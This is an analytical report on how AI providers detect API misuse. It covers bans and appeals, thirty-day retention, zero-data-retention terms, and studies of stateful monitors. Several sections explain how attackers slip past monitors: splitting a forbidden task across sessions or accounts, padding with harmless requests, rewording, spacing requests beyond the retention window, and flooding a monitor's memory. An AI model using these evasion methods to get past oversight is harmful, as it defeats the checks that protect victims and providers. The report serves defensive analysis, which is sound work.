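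OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 describes escalating responses based on classifier scores. If a customer's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If such requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, it stops the whole organisation's access to the model. OpenAI can act sooner on cybersecurity risks by temporarily revoking access to certain models for customers without ZDR when suspicious traffic passes set thresholds.

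Some interruptions are not among these steps. When OpenAI holds back an answer to a biology or cybersecurity request for further checks, the notice does not in itself mean that OpenAI has found a violation, according to its *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*.

Anthropic likewise ties its warnings to thresholds, which it measures across the customer's entire API account. It can also put an organisation on hold for unusual activity while the members' individual accounts remain in good standing. All of this still applies to customers with ZDR. Where Anthropic temporarily allows ZDR with its Covered Models, it still enforces its usage policy and can withdraw the arrangement after misuse.

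Measuring the account as a whole disadvantages customers with many end users. If the law firm's software supplier serves 500 firms through one account, a single abusive user at one firm could cause all 500 to lose their contract tool. OpenAI's safety identifiers make this less likely, so a supplier that tells the provider nothing about its users runs a greater risk of losing service.

A customer who thinks the provider has made a mistake can appeal. OpenAI puts an appeal link in its warning and closure emails and asks for the organisation's ID, relevant details of its activity and why it thinks the decision was wrong. If someone has stolen the customer's key, the appeal should give the dates of the intrusion and the steps taken since. Anthropic requires the customer to log in with the banned account to use its appeal form.

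An appeal is the customer's best chance to supply context that the reviewer lacked, but the customer can do this only if they know which request is in question. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer who received a warning after ordinary coding work in Codex complains that OpenAI's reply to an appeal identified neither the prompt nor the rule. In *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning*, a developer in Kazakhstan reports losing an API organisation on 30 March 2026, and says that OpenAI rejected the appeal in less than a day and never named a violation.

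Forum posts come from people who feel wronged, and OpenAI's reasons are unknown in both cases, so the posts are not evidence of how common such treatment is. They are consistent with OpenAI's terms, in which the company promises only that it "may notify you with details and reasons". Some vagueness is defensible, because an attacker who learned exactly which sentence had triggered a flag would rewrite it. But an honest customer has to guess which of thousands of requests to explain. Anthropic's access feed would help because it identifies each message that an employee opened, although Anthropic designed it for another purpose.

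### Bans and reversals in the published figures

Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025) and 1.45 million in the second half (*System Trust and Reporting*, January 2026). In the first half of 2026 it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans (*System Trust and Reporting*, July 2026).

The 2026 total works out to about 63,000 bans a day. People may have read some of the content that led to them, but at that rate software must have made most of the decisions. The figures include bans for breaking Anthropic's terms or its rules on supported countries, so a ban doesn't necessarily mean that anyone used Claude for something dangerous.

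About one appeal in nine succeeded, but that rate may not hold for all bans, because fewer than 4% of banned users appealed and they were probably not typical. A business that has lost its service has much more reason to appeal than someone running thousands of fake accounts has to contest each ban. The 42,000 reversals amount to 0.4% of all bans. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the true figure would be nearer 11%, or 1.2 million accounts, and the published data are not enough to narrow that range.

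These figures are even less informative about businesses, because Anthropic does not separate API accounts from consumer accounts. A free account opened to send spam counts the same as the account of a company whose product depends on Claude. API accounts could be a very small share of the 11.4 million, and their error rate could be higher or lower than the average.

European law requires more detailed reports, but only for some services. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers certain parts of Claude.ai. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT, its search function, custom versions of ChatGPT, the developer forum and the video tool Sora, and neither document covers the API.

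The headline figures on OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page cover government requests for data and reports of child sexual abuse material, but include no totals for bans or appeals. Microsoft's description of its review procedure has no totals either. A law firm choosing between the three can compare their rules on who may read a flagged contract, but not how often reviewers actually read one.

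## What can a provider detect by keeping traffic for thirty days?

A provider that keeps traffic can detect misuse that is visible only when requests sent days or weeks apart are compared. Research from 2025 and 2026 supports this. In one test, a monitor that had access to earlier sessions caught 75% of attacks, while one that checked each session separately caught 45%. The evidence for keeping traffic for thirty days in particular is much weaker. No provider has published a comparison of shorter and longer windows, and Anthropic's accounts of two large espionage campaigns do not establish that stored text exposed either of them.

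### Misuse that shows only across requests

In best-of-N jailbreaking, an example Anthropic gives, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will get through. Each variation may look like a borderline question on its own, so a provider needs some record of earlier requests to recognize the attack. It probably does not need thirty days of text, because a script can send all the variations within an hour and a count of flags per account would often be enough.

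Split tasks are harder to detect. In a decomposition attack, the attacker divides a forbidden job into parts that ordinary people also ask for, gets each part done in a separate conversation and assembles the results elsewhere, so only the combination is suspicious. In an analysis of 13,873 observations of malicious activity, Anthropic likewise found that the highest-risk actors stood out by how they used AI agents to orchestrate an attack.

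Attackers can also spread the parts over several accounts, which is one reason OpenAI gives for looking beyond single interactions. The provider must then work out which accounts belong together. It can use payment details, IP addresses and similar records, which it can keep without keeping any prompts.

To catch a thief using a stolen key, the provider has to notice a departure from the owner's normal use. It can detect some departures without reading any text, such as a law firm's key suddenly sending thousands of requests at three in the morning. A careful thief would avoid that, so the provider would need to look at the content for unusual requests, such as a question about how to scan a network when the firm has never asked one before.

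When an AI agent exceeds its instructions, a single request often contains most of the evidence, because it usually includes the agent's earlier steps. The provider needs to keep traffic for longer when a task runs over several sessions or when one agent hands parts of the work to other agents.

### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose that 1 account in a million belongs to an attacker, and that attackers are twice as likely as legitimate users to send a certain kind of request, such as a question about what security software can detect. One such request doubles the odds that the account is an attacker's, to about 2 in a million. No provider would act on that. But if every further request doubles the odds again, then after *n* requests:

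odds = (1 / 1,000,000) × 2ⁿ

If an account's odds of being abusive start at about one to a million and each request doubles them, twenty requests make the odds roughly even. Ten more raise them to about 1,000 to 1, although no single request was more than faintly suspicious.

The retention window limits how many requests the provider can count. An attacker who sends one every three days leaves only ten in a 30-day window. If each request doubles the odds that the account is an attacker's, ten requests multiply them by 1,024, which raises a one-in-a-million probability to only about 0.1%.

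| Retention window | Attacker sends one request every three days | Attacker sends one request a day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 2 requests, 0.0004% | 7 requests, 0.01% |
| 30 days | 10 requests, 0.1% | 30 requests, 99.9% |
| 60 days | 20 requests, 51% | 60 requests, almost 100% |
| 90 days | 30 requests, 99.9% | 90 requests, almost 100% |

With these invented numbers, a provider that keeps traffic for thirty days can catch the daily attacker but not the patient one. The patient attacker, however, needs two months instead of three weeks to finish a job of 20 requests. That delay would matter a great deal to a criminal racing to exploit a newly published software flaw, and much less to a spy.

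The calculation assumes that each request is independent evidence, which is often untrue of real traffic. A security engineer who asks one question about detection software this month will probably ask twenty. If an attacker who asks the first question is just as likely to ask the other nineteen, those nineteen don't help tell the two apart, and the odds stay at 2 in a million. A monitor that still multiplies the odds for every request will flag people who do security work all day.

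The example also leaves out the attacker's ordinary requests, which are slight evidence that the account is legitimate. Suppose 10% of legitimate requests are of the suspicious kind, compared with 20% of the attacker's. Each ordinary request then multiplies the odds that the account is an attacker's by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. On average it now takes around 310 requests, about 62 of them suspicious, to reach even odds. If an attacker adds enough harmless requests to bring the suspicious share down to 10%, this measure can't distinguish them from legitimate users, however long the provider keeps the traffic.

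Detection also depends on linking requests to the right person. If the attacker divides 20 requests among four accounts, each account reaches only 32 in a million. The opposite mistake, treating many people as one, hurts customers. If a software supplier sends many firms' requests under one key, twenty harmless questions from twenty lawyers can look like they came from one attacker. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that without a reliable way to link accounts, even a complete history of requests may not separate an attacker from ordinary users.

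### What monitors with memory have caught

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) tests "stateful defences" for language models, which keep a buffer of a user's past prompts and answers and block the user if the accumulated evidence points to misuse. These defences need a stable identifier for each user, which API traffic often lacks.

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) built a monitor that stores much less. After each session, a language model reads the answers and marks which items on an expert-written list the session produced. The list might include a copied login page and code that sends email. The monitor stores these yes/no marks for each account and flags the account when they cover enough of the parts that a listed attack requires. The monitor never removes a mark, so an attacker cannot dilute the record with harmless sessions.

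On 336 test histories, Magnet caught 75.0% of attacks (126 of 168), while a judge that read one session at a time caught 44.6% (75 of 168). The published scores imply that Magnet also wrongly flagged about six of the 168 harmless histories, and the single-session judge about three. At Magnet's rate, a million ordinary accounts would produce some 36,000 false positives. The test covered two kinds of harm and assumed that the attacker stayed on one account.

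*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that pools evidence across accounts to catch attackers who use many of them. An ordinary monitor scores how suspicious each request is. The system then turns the request's text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they belong to one campaign. About 99% of requests skip this last step and are hardly delayed.

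In simulated traffic with ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the system caught 81.1–87.2% of campaigns while refusing something in 2.35–3.09% of harmless conversations. A monitor without memory caught 75.0% at a false-positive rate of 2.72%. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the system caught 65.8% of campaigns and the monitor without memory caught 55%, both at a false-positive rate of 1.47%.

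Pooling clearly helped, but those false-positive rates are far too high to justify blocking. Real traffic probably has far more than a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, and Brown and colleagues report that memory's advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows very large.

Their six testers, who had full knowledge of the system, spent two months trying to defeat it. The system unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreaks as well as split tasks, because the testers reused variants of the same trick. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, but a longer history within one conversation stopped helping past a certain point. This is good evidence for comparing sessions, at least when attackers repeat themselves.

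A longer record does not always help, however. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested the same language model with three views of 26 attacks: one session at a time, the full log, or up to 50 messages that a ranking program scored as most telling. Another model then reworded the sessions that had given the attacks away, until the model that saw one session at a time accepted as many of them as possible, and Azarafrooz repeated the test.

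| What the judge read | Original attacks caught | Reworded attacks caught | Difficult harmless cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
| The full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
| Up to 50 selected messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

Every log fitted within the model's reading limit, so the full-log judge had all the evidence, but it still missed half of the reworded attacks. The messages that revealed the attacks were lost among harmless ones. The ranking of the three methods is tentative because the test used only 26 attacks and models from a single developer, but the result suggests that a provider can have the whole record and still miss attacks in it. The method that did best on the reworded attacks also had to store less text than the other method that looked across sessions.

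A small memory is vulnerable because an attacker can fill it. Isak and Dressman tested a similar method that kept the 20 most suspicious messages. When they copied one attack session's messages 25 times, the copies displaced the other evidence, and the share of attacks caught fell from 59% to 43%. The share caught by Magnet, which ignores repetition, stayed between 62% and 73%.

Detection also has to come early enough to be useful. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. Some transcripts contained split tasks, and others contained prompt injection, in which an email or web page carries hidden instructions that the agent follows as if they came from the user. Given one harmful and one harmless transcript, monitors that judged the agent's actions would score the harmful one higher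 about 95% of the time for split tasks and 99% for injections. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation would do so only 52% of the time for injections, barely better than chance.

Pramod and colleagues then asked whether a monitor's first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harm. Every monitor did poorly on split tasks. A flag before that period interrupts work that is still harmless, and a flag after it comes too late to keep data from being stolen. A provider that keeps traffic can still use a late flag to ban the account, warn the victims and improve its classifiers, though this is a smaller benefit than stopping the attack.

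### What exposed the known campaigns?

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Their software divided the work into tasks that each looked legitimate by itself, such as scanning a system or testing a password. They also told Claude that they worked for security firms doing defensive tests. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The operation closely matches the misuse that providers say they need stored traffic to catch.

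Anthropic's only explanation of how it caught the attackers is that "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection". This implies that it kept some record across requests, but not necessarily their text. At its peak the campaign made thousands of requests, at a rate of several per second, and a simple counter would be enough to show that no human was typing them. Brown and colleagues describe Anthropic as combining evidence from separate sessions, which is plausible but more specific than what Anthropic wrote. Anthropic also does not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot tell whether a week of history would have been enough to detect it.

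Stored records probably mattered more for investigating the attacks than for first detecting them. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying victims. Its investigators used Claude to analyze very large amounts of data, and they could hardly have reconstructed the attacks from counts alone.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a similar operation by Chinese-speaking attackers who targeted roughly fifty organisations. They took student data from an education company, gained access to a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. A lead agent divided the work among many other agents running in parallel. The attackers saved their target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions so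 each session could resume where the last had stopped.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* uses this case to illustrate why a provider needs to look across requests. The case offers only limited support for that claim, because Anthropic doesn't explain how it discovered the operation. The attackers' saved notes may even have made a single request more revealing. If an agent starts a session by loading a list of targets and stolen passwords from such notes, a classifier can find both in one request without any history.

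The stolen-key cases in the same report are better evidence for monitoring over weeks. One criminal group used a customer's key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys, using software that rotated among them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own. A monitor that compared each key's new traffic with its owner's earlier use would have had weeks to notice the change. Statistics on volume, timing and subject might have been enough, without the prompts themselves.

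None of this tests Anthropic's 2026 retention rule, which applies only to its strongest models. The misuse in the September report took place on less capable Claude models, apart from one case of distillation. Anthropic says the safeguards on its strongest models greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber work. Attackers may also have avoided those models, or some misuse may have gone unnoticed. The report therefore cannot show that the 30-day record has caught a cyberattack, or that it is unnecessary.

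### Why thirty days?

Anthropic argues that a provider must store data for "a meaningful period of time" to connect events across sessions and accounts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that this doesn't justify 30 days specifically. Anthropic also hasn't disclosed how much history its newer monitoring system, which works on content in the customer's own storage, examines at a time. An attacker who knows that window can space requests to avoid detection, which is a reason to keep it secret. But the 30-day rule is already public, so Anthropic would reveal little by explaining why it chose that number.

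Thirty days was also a common retention period before the present dispute. OpenAI adopted it for API data in March 2023, when few customers ran agents for hours at a time. Providers may well have carried the number over by convention rather than chosen it by studying how long attacks last.

Known attacks vary too much in length for any one retention window to be the obvious choice. In one case from the September report, criminals stole a software company's data in bulk within hours of gaining access. In another, they used a single stolen token to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. For attacks like these, a day of history may be as useful as a month. The stolen-key campaigns lasted three weeks or more, and a well-funded spy could take far longer.

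The 30-day limit also matters less for traffic that a classifier has flagged, because Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years. If an attacker spreads an attack over more than a month, the older requests leave no record only if none of them was flagged. The limit therefore matters most for attacks in which each part looks innocent, which are also the attacks that monitors are worst at detecting.

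A provider could measure how much a thirty-day window helps by running the same monitor on one day, seven days and thirty days of the traffic it already stores, and counting the confirmed cases and false positives for each. It would also have to report how many of those cases its ordinary classifiers had caught while handling the requests. Otherwise, readers couldn't tell whether the provider would have caught most of the attackers anyway. In Brown and colleagues' simulation, the monitor without memory already found 55 to 75% of campaigns.

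No provider has published such a comparison. The studies measure history in requests, messages or sessions, not in days, and they use simulated attacks whose timing may not resemble that of real ones. They make it likely that a provider that keeps past traffic will catch more misuse than one that doesn't, but they can't show how much of the gain comes in the first day and how much in the fourth week.

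### Keeping scores instead of text

In the example with 20 requests, the provider doesn't need to reread old prompts. A classifier scores each request as it arrives, and the provider updates one number for the account and can then delete the prompt. It could keep the number for a year. A provider that kept only scores might therefore catch the patient attacker whom thirty days of stored text would miss, while holding far less customer data.

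Isak and Dressman object that a single score forces the provider to judge each request too soon. A login page is harmless until someone uses the same account to request an email asking a person to sign in there. If the provider has already scored the page zero and deleted it, it can't revise the score in light of the email. Magnet's marks avoid some of this loss because they record what a session produced instead of how bad it looked. They would also reveal little about most customers. A law firm that only summarises contracts would have an almost blank record, however many contracts it sent.

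But the marks cover only what experts thought to put on the list. If investigators discover a new kind of attack in October and add its parts to the list, they cannot check September's sessions for those parts once the text is gone. This is a stronger argument for keeping text than the need to add up suspicion, because a score cannot account for a kind of attack that nobody had thought of when the request arrived. The length of the window is therefore the time the provider has to learn of a new method and search for earlier uses of it.

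Vectors keep more of the original meaning. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that stores two vectors and its decision for each request, but no account information. One vector represents what the text literally says. The other comes from a model trained to place the scattered parts of one harmful goal close together. If a new request nearly matches an old one in literal meaning, the monitor repeats its earlier decision. Otherwise, it blocks the request if the second vector is close enough to that of any earlier request.

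TwinGate interrupted more than 76% of harmful goals that were absent from its training data, while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. That false-positive rate is much lower than those in Brown and colleagues' simulation, though the two tests used different traffic and counted different things. In a stricter test with one version of each attack, TwinGate intervened at request 2.65 on average, so the attacker typically got one or two answers first.

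It is less clear whether a customer with confidential data should prefer that the provider keep vectors instead of text. A vector that represents the literal meaning of a merger agreement still contains information about the merger, so a firm that has promised to leave no copy with outsiders may not be able to accept it. A count of flags or a row of yes/no marks reveals much less but supports fewer kinds of detection.

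Scores and vectors are also poor evidence for deciding whether a flag was right. To clear an innocent customer, a reviewer needs the requests themselves or the customer's explanation. The provider can delete its copy of the requests and still get both from a customer who has kept a copy and is willing to share it.

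## What does zero data retention promise, and what does it leave out?

Zero data retention (ZDR) limits what a provider stores after it answers a request, but not what it scans while answering. Every provider makes exceptions, and these differ more than a buyer would expect from the names of the terms. If a classifier flags a written prompt, Anthropic may keep it for up to two years under ZDR, while OpenAI normally keeps none of the text.

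### The terms in late 2026

Three cloud companies sell other developers' models and set their own terms. Microsoft offers modified abuse monitoring on Azure. Amazon Web Services (AWS) lets each customer choose a retention mode on Bedrock, its service with models from several developers, as AWS's *Data retention* describes. Google Cloud's rules for Google's own models depend mainly on which contract the customer signed, according to its *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*.

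| Terms | Who qualifies | What the provider does not store | May people read content to check for abuse? | Do classifiers still run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | Everyone | Nothing is exempt; logs last up to 30 days | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, modified abuse monitoring | Approved customers | Content in abuse logs | Only images flagged as possible child abuse material | Yes |
| OpenAI, ZDR | Approved customers | Content in abuse logs, and answers that some features would otherwise save | Only images flagged as possible child abuse material | Yes |
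| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI imposes it on particular customers with ZDR or modified abuse monitoring | Content that no classifier flags | Yes, if flagged | Yes |
| Anthropic, ZDR | Approved organisations | Unflagged content, for eligible features | Anthropic does not rule it out for flagged content | Yes |
| Microsoft, modified abuse monitoring | Approved managed customers | Content held for human review | No | Yes |
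| AWS, mode "none" | Anyone, for models that allow it; otherwise by approval | All prompts and outputs | Only suspected child abuse material | Yes |
| AWS, mode "default" | Everyone | Depends on the model | Only suspected child abuse material | Yes |
| AWS, mode "aws_review" | Anyone who switches it on | Depends on the model | Yes, for models whose developer requires it | Yes |
| Google Cloud, own models, master agreement | Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement | Prompts for abuse monitoring | No | Probably |
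| Google Cloud, own models, online terms | Everyone else | Prompts that raise no suspicion | Yes, if flagged | Yes |

Google exempts master-agreement customers from prompt logging but doesn't say whether it also turns off the classifiers that would trigger it. It probably leaves them on, since it would have little reason to turn them off. For customers on the online terms, Google can keep suspicious prompts for up to 90 days, three times the usual period. An earlier version of Google Cloud's rules let these customers apply for an exemption with a form, but the current version doesn't mention one for Google's own models.

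On Bedrock, a customer's mode caps how much data AWS may retain, and each model requires a minimum level of retention. Claude Opus 4.8's minimum is "none", so AWS stores nothing from it whichever mode the customer has set. For OpenAI's models, apart from the open-weight ones, AWS keeps flagged traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. If a customer that has set "none" calls one of these models without approval for ZDR, the request fails with an error and AWS stores no text.

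That protection works only if somebody has chosen the mode. New accounts start on "inherit", which applies each model's own default, and the setting covers one region at a time. AWS re:Post's *Automate Bedrock Zero Data Retention Across All Accounts in Your Organization* warns administrators that a company-wide policy can forbid every mode except "none" but doesn't set the mode. An administrator who only adds the policy leaves all the accounts on "inherit".

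Google uses the term most loosely. For one model, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), it may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days. Google Cloud still says these logs meet ZDR standards for master-agreement customers, because they sit inside the customer's own cloud environment and Google has no right to have people review them. Anthropic has also begun to use the name for an arrangement that sends the record to storage the customer controls, and it now calls its older terms "Legacy ZDR". In both cases "zero" refers to what the provider's staff can access, and a 30-day copy may still exist. Buyers therefore need to ask who holds the copy as well as how long it is kept.

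### Who can get these terms

Customers must get OpenAI's approval and accept further conditions before they can use ZDR or modified abuse monitoring. They can then choose one for their whole organisation or set each project separately. A hospital could use ZDR for patient records and ordinary logging for its public website.

Anthropic also decides case by case, and its approval covers a single organisation on its platform. If a hospital group opens a new organisation for a clinic it has bought, it has to apply again, even under the same account. Both companies document how to apply, but not how they decide whether to approve a request.

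A developer's approval for zero data retention (ZDR) doesn't cover use of the same model through a cloud company. A customer with ZDR on OpenAI's own API has to apply again for ZDR when using OpenAI's models through Google, where the customer's account team sends the request to OpenAI for review. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* states that turning off the storage setting in each request does not switch on ZDR there. On Bedrock, AWS works with the developer to assess each account and each model, and Anthropic makes the decision for Claude models.

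On Azure, only managed customers, broadly those with a Microsoft account team, can apply for modified abuse monitoring. Customers looking for zero data retention may not recognize the option by that name. Lesson (2026) asked on Microsoft's forum, *How can I get a zero data retention agreement*, on behalf of a platform that processes property appraisals. A moderator from Microsoft's external staff replied that Azure had no public, self-service plan for zero data retention and no setting to shorten the storage period. Two days later, a volunteer moderator said that modified abuse monitoring was the way to stop the storage. The volunteer's answer fits Microsoft's documentation better, but a business that read only the first reply might have given up.

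After approval, customers can usually check that the setting is on. Anthropic shows the retention period in the account's privacy settings, and Google displays a banner on the model's page. Customers still have to trust that the provider has deleted the text.

### Three requests from a hospital group

Suppose a hospital group has ZDR with OpenAI and Anthropic, and uses models that allow it. During the day, a doctor asks for a summary of one discharge letter. Overnight, a program submits 40,000 old letters as a batch to be sorted by diagnosis. The next morning, a toxicologist asks about a patient poisoned with an organophosphate, one of a class of chemicals that includes pesticides and nerve agents, and a classifier flags the question.

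| Request | What OpenAI keeps | What Anthropic keeps |
|---|---|---|
| One discharge letter | No text; possibly an encrypted cache for up to 24 hours | No text; possibly a cache in memory; classifier results |
| Batch of 40,000 letters | The batch, until the hospital deletes it | The batch, for 29 days |
| Flagged toxicology question | No text | Possibly the question and answer, for up to two years; classifier results |

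ZDR was made for cases like the single letter, and there its promise largely holds. Some metadata remains, as does the cache of the model's intermediate calculations. Anthropic keeps these calculations in memory and deletes them promptly when the cache expires. By default, Google writes the calculations for supported Gemini models to encrypted storage for up to 24 hours when memory runs short, and a customer whose policy forbids storage has to turn this off.

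Metadata includes billing records, usage statistics and classifier results. Anthropic says it retains classifier results for ZDR customers to enforce its usage policy. These kinds of metadata reveal little about a discharge letter, but a schema can carry patient information by accident. A developer who wants answers in a fixed format supplies a schema, which lists the fields and sometimes the values allowed in them. Anthropic caches the schema for up to 24 hours after its last use, and OpenAI classes schemas as system data, which it may store outside the region the customer chose. If the hospital's programmer had typed patients' names into the allowed values, the names would get less protection than the letters.

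Even when an endpoint (the address for one API function) qualifies for zero data retention, some features store content briefly. OpenAI stores spoken answers for an hour so that a conversation can continue. Its background mode, for answers that take a long time, keeps the response on disk for about ten minutes so that the customer can collect it.

A batch can't work without storage. Anthropic's *Batch processing* explains that the customer submits many requests together, Anthropic processes them later, and the customer's program checks back for the results. Anthropic therefore has to hold the letters until it processes them and the summaries until the hospital fetches them. At OpenAI, ZDR covers the abuse logs for every endpoint, so the letters stay out of those logs, but OpenAI still stores the batch itself as application state.

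Uploaded files work the same way at both companies. So do OpenAI's hosted agents and Anthropic's Managed Agents, whose session transcripts stay until the customer deletes them. Anthropic's code execution tool, which runs programs on Anthropic's machines, can leave data there for up to 30 days. Google's Deep Research agent stores session data for seven days, and customers can't turn this off.

The hospital might not notice that ZDR didn't cover its batch. Anthropic warns customers with ZDR not to rely on the API to block features that fall outside the arrangement. The batch would run normally, and 40,000 patients' letters would stay on Anthropic's servers for 29 days despite the group's "zero data retention" contract. The hospital could avoid this by sending the letters one at a time as plain requests, but it would then have to manage its own queue.

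Anthropic recommends that hospitals use its "HIPAA readiness" terms, named after the American health privacy law, instead of ZDR. These terms allow storage but require encryption, access controls and audit logs. They also block most uncovered features, so the overnight batch would have failed with an error. A hospital would therefore be safer from this mistake under terms that permit some retention than under ZDR. The two arrangements also cover different features. ZDR covers the tool that fetches web pages, if the customer configures it correctly, but HIPAA readiness does not, so a request that succeeds under ZDR may still break the hospital's healthcare agreement.

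If a model sends a patient's details to another company's service, that company's retention rules apply. A provider's own tools can also store data. When customers use its search tool, Google Cloud stores search queries derived from prompts for up to three days, without linking them to the customer. It keeps prompts and outputs that use its Maps tool for 30 days. Customers can avoid this storage only by not using the tools.

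The two providers differ most in how they handle a flagged question. OpenAI may block the toxicologist's request or hold back the answer, but under ordinary zero data retention terms it does not save the text, and its staff cannot read it. Anthropic may save both the question and the answer for up to two years.

The two-year limit is the same without ZDR, so Anthropic's ZDR terms change only the handling of everything else.

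In an invented example, the group sends 20,000 requests a day and classifiers wrongly flag 0.1% of them, or 20 a day. If Anthropic kept every flagged exchange for the full two years, it would eventually hold about 14,600, compared with 600,000 in a complete 30-day log. ZDR would therefore prevent almost all of the storage, but the remaining exchanges would be kept 24 times as long and would come disproportionately from departments such as toxicology and infectious disease. Anthropic says only that it *may* keep flagged content and doesn't say how often it does, so the true number could be far lower.

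The exception has a reasonable purpose, since without it Anthropic could detect an attacker with ZDR and have no evidence to investigate. But a hospital can't rely on Anthropic's ZDR terms to keep a promise to patients that no AI company stores their records, because it can't control what a classifier flags.

### Flagged images and withdrawn terms

Even under ZDR, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for human review, citing its legal duty to report such material. This is its only permanent exception for content. AWS may also store and review a flagged image to decide whether it is abuse material.

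Few customers would object to the purpose, but the provider keeps an image once a classifier flags it, before any person has confirmed that it is abuse material. Doctors sometimes photograph a child's injuries for a child-protection case, and a classifier could wrongly flag such a picture. A reviewer would then see a patient's photograph that the hospital was entitled to hold. A hospital that handles such pictures would do better to keep them out of the API than to rely on its ZDR terms.

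OpenAI can withdraw ZDR or modified abuse monitoring from a particular customer for particular models, but only for content that classifiers flag. It calls this Safety Retention. Another option, Private Retention, lets software but not staff examine stored content.

OpenAI must tell the customer in writing before Safety Retention begins, though it sets no minimum notice period. The notice gives a hospital time to move its patient data to another model or provider, but it also gives a dishonest customer time to stop or open a different account. Safety Retention can't recover text that OpenAI has already deleted, so it helps mainly against abuse that continues after the notice. Its most likely use is against a customer who is not the abuser, such as a software company with one dangerous end user among thousands.

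A hospital that has signed OpenAI's healthcare agreement is allowed to keep sending patient information to the covered endpoints under Safety Retention, but its patients may still mind that someone at OpenAI might read a flagged part of it.

### What approval asks of the customer

A provider that keeps less evidence expects the customer to do more. OpenAI holds customers with ZDR or modified abuse monitoring responsible for their users' conduct and for any moderation and reporting the law requires. AWS holds every Bedrock customer responsible for its end users' inputs and the outputs they receive. It emails questions about suspected abuse to the address on the account and may suspend a customer who doesn't answer. If that address belongs to an engineer who has left the hospital, the group could miss the message and lose its AI tools.

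The hospital needs rules for its staff, a way to find out who sent a given request, and its own record of the prompts, because under OpenAI's ZDR terms no other copy may exist. When OpenAI blocks the toxicologist's question and the hospital wants to appeal, OpenAI has no text to reread, so the hospital must find the question, get the toxicologist's explanation and decide how much of the patient's case it can disclose.

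ZDR therefore moves the log more often than it eliminates it. This still improves privacy, because the hospital already holds the patient's record, its staff already work under a duty of confidence, and no additional company can see a log kept on the hospital's own servers. But the hospital has to protect that log, and its clinicians may dislike having their employer store every question they ask.

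Anthropic also requires an organisation with ZDR to send requests from web pages through its own server, rather than directly from the user's browser. Anthropic doesn't present this as a safety measure, but it lets the hospital check and record all browser traffic on that server. OpenAI's moderation endpoint scores text for harmful content and stores nothing, so the hospital could screen messages with it without creating another copy.

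These duties become much harder to meet if the group also offers patients a chatbot on its website, since the group may not know who they are. Unless it gives OpenAI a safety identifier for each patient, the whole organisation could lose access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models because of one patient's suspicious requests.

### What screening still catches under ZDR

Under zero data retention, providers can still catch a request that is dangerous by itself. Applications and AI agents resend earlier turns or steps with each request, so providers can also catch anything dangerous in those.

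Customers with ZDR may face stricter screening than others. On models it rates as a high or critical cybersecurity risk, OpenAI blocks individual suspicious requests from ZDR customers, sometimes partway through an answer, in addition to applying its account-level limits, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. The document doesn't explain the difference, but a likely reason is that OpenAI can investigate a default customer's request afterwards and can't do so with a ZDR customer's. The hospital's security team could see routine tests of its own network fail more often than under default terms. OpenAI vets security professionals for access to less restricted models, but that approval doesn't include ZDR, so the team would have to obtain each separately.

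Providers can also count flags without keeping the flagged text. According to an earlier version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS used classifier results to spot recurring violations and could share those results with the models' developers, but it stored no prompts or outputs, and no one read them. The classifier results that Anthropic retains allow the same kind of counting.

How much a count of flagged requests can reveal depends on what the provider can link it to. The hospital group described earlier has 20 false positives a day, and a thief with a stolen login might add five flagged requests a day. If the false positives occur at random, their daily total typically varies by four or five, so one day of theft would be hard to distinguish from normal variation. Over 30 days, the thief would add 150 flags to an expected 600, while random variation would be only about 25,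 so the increase would be obvious.

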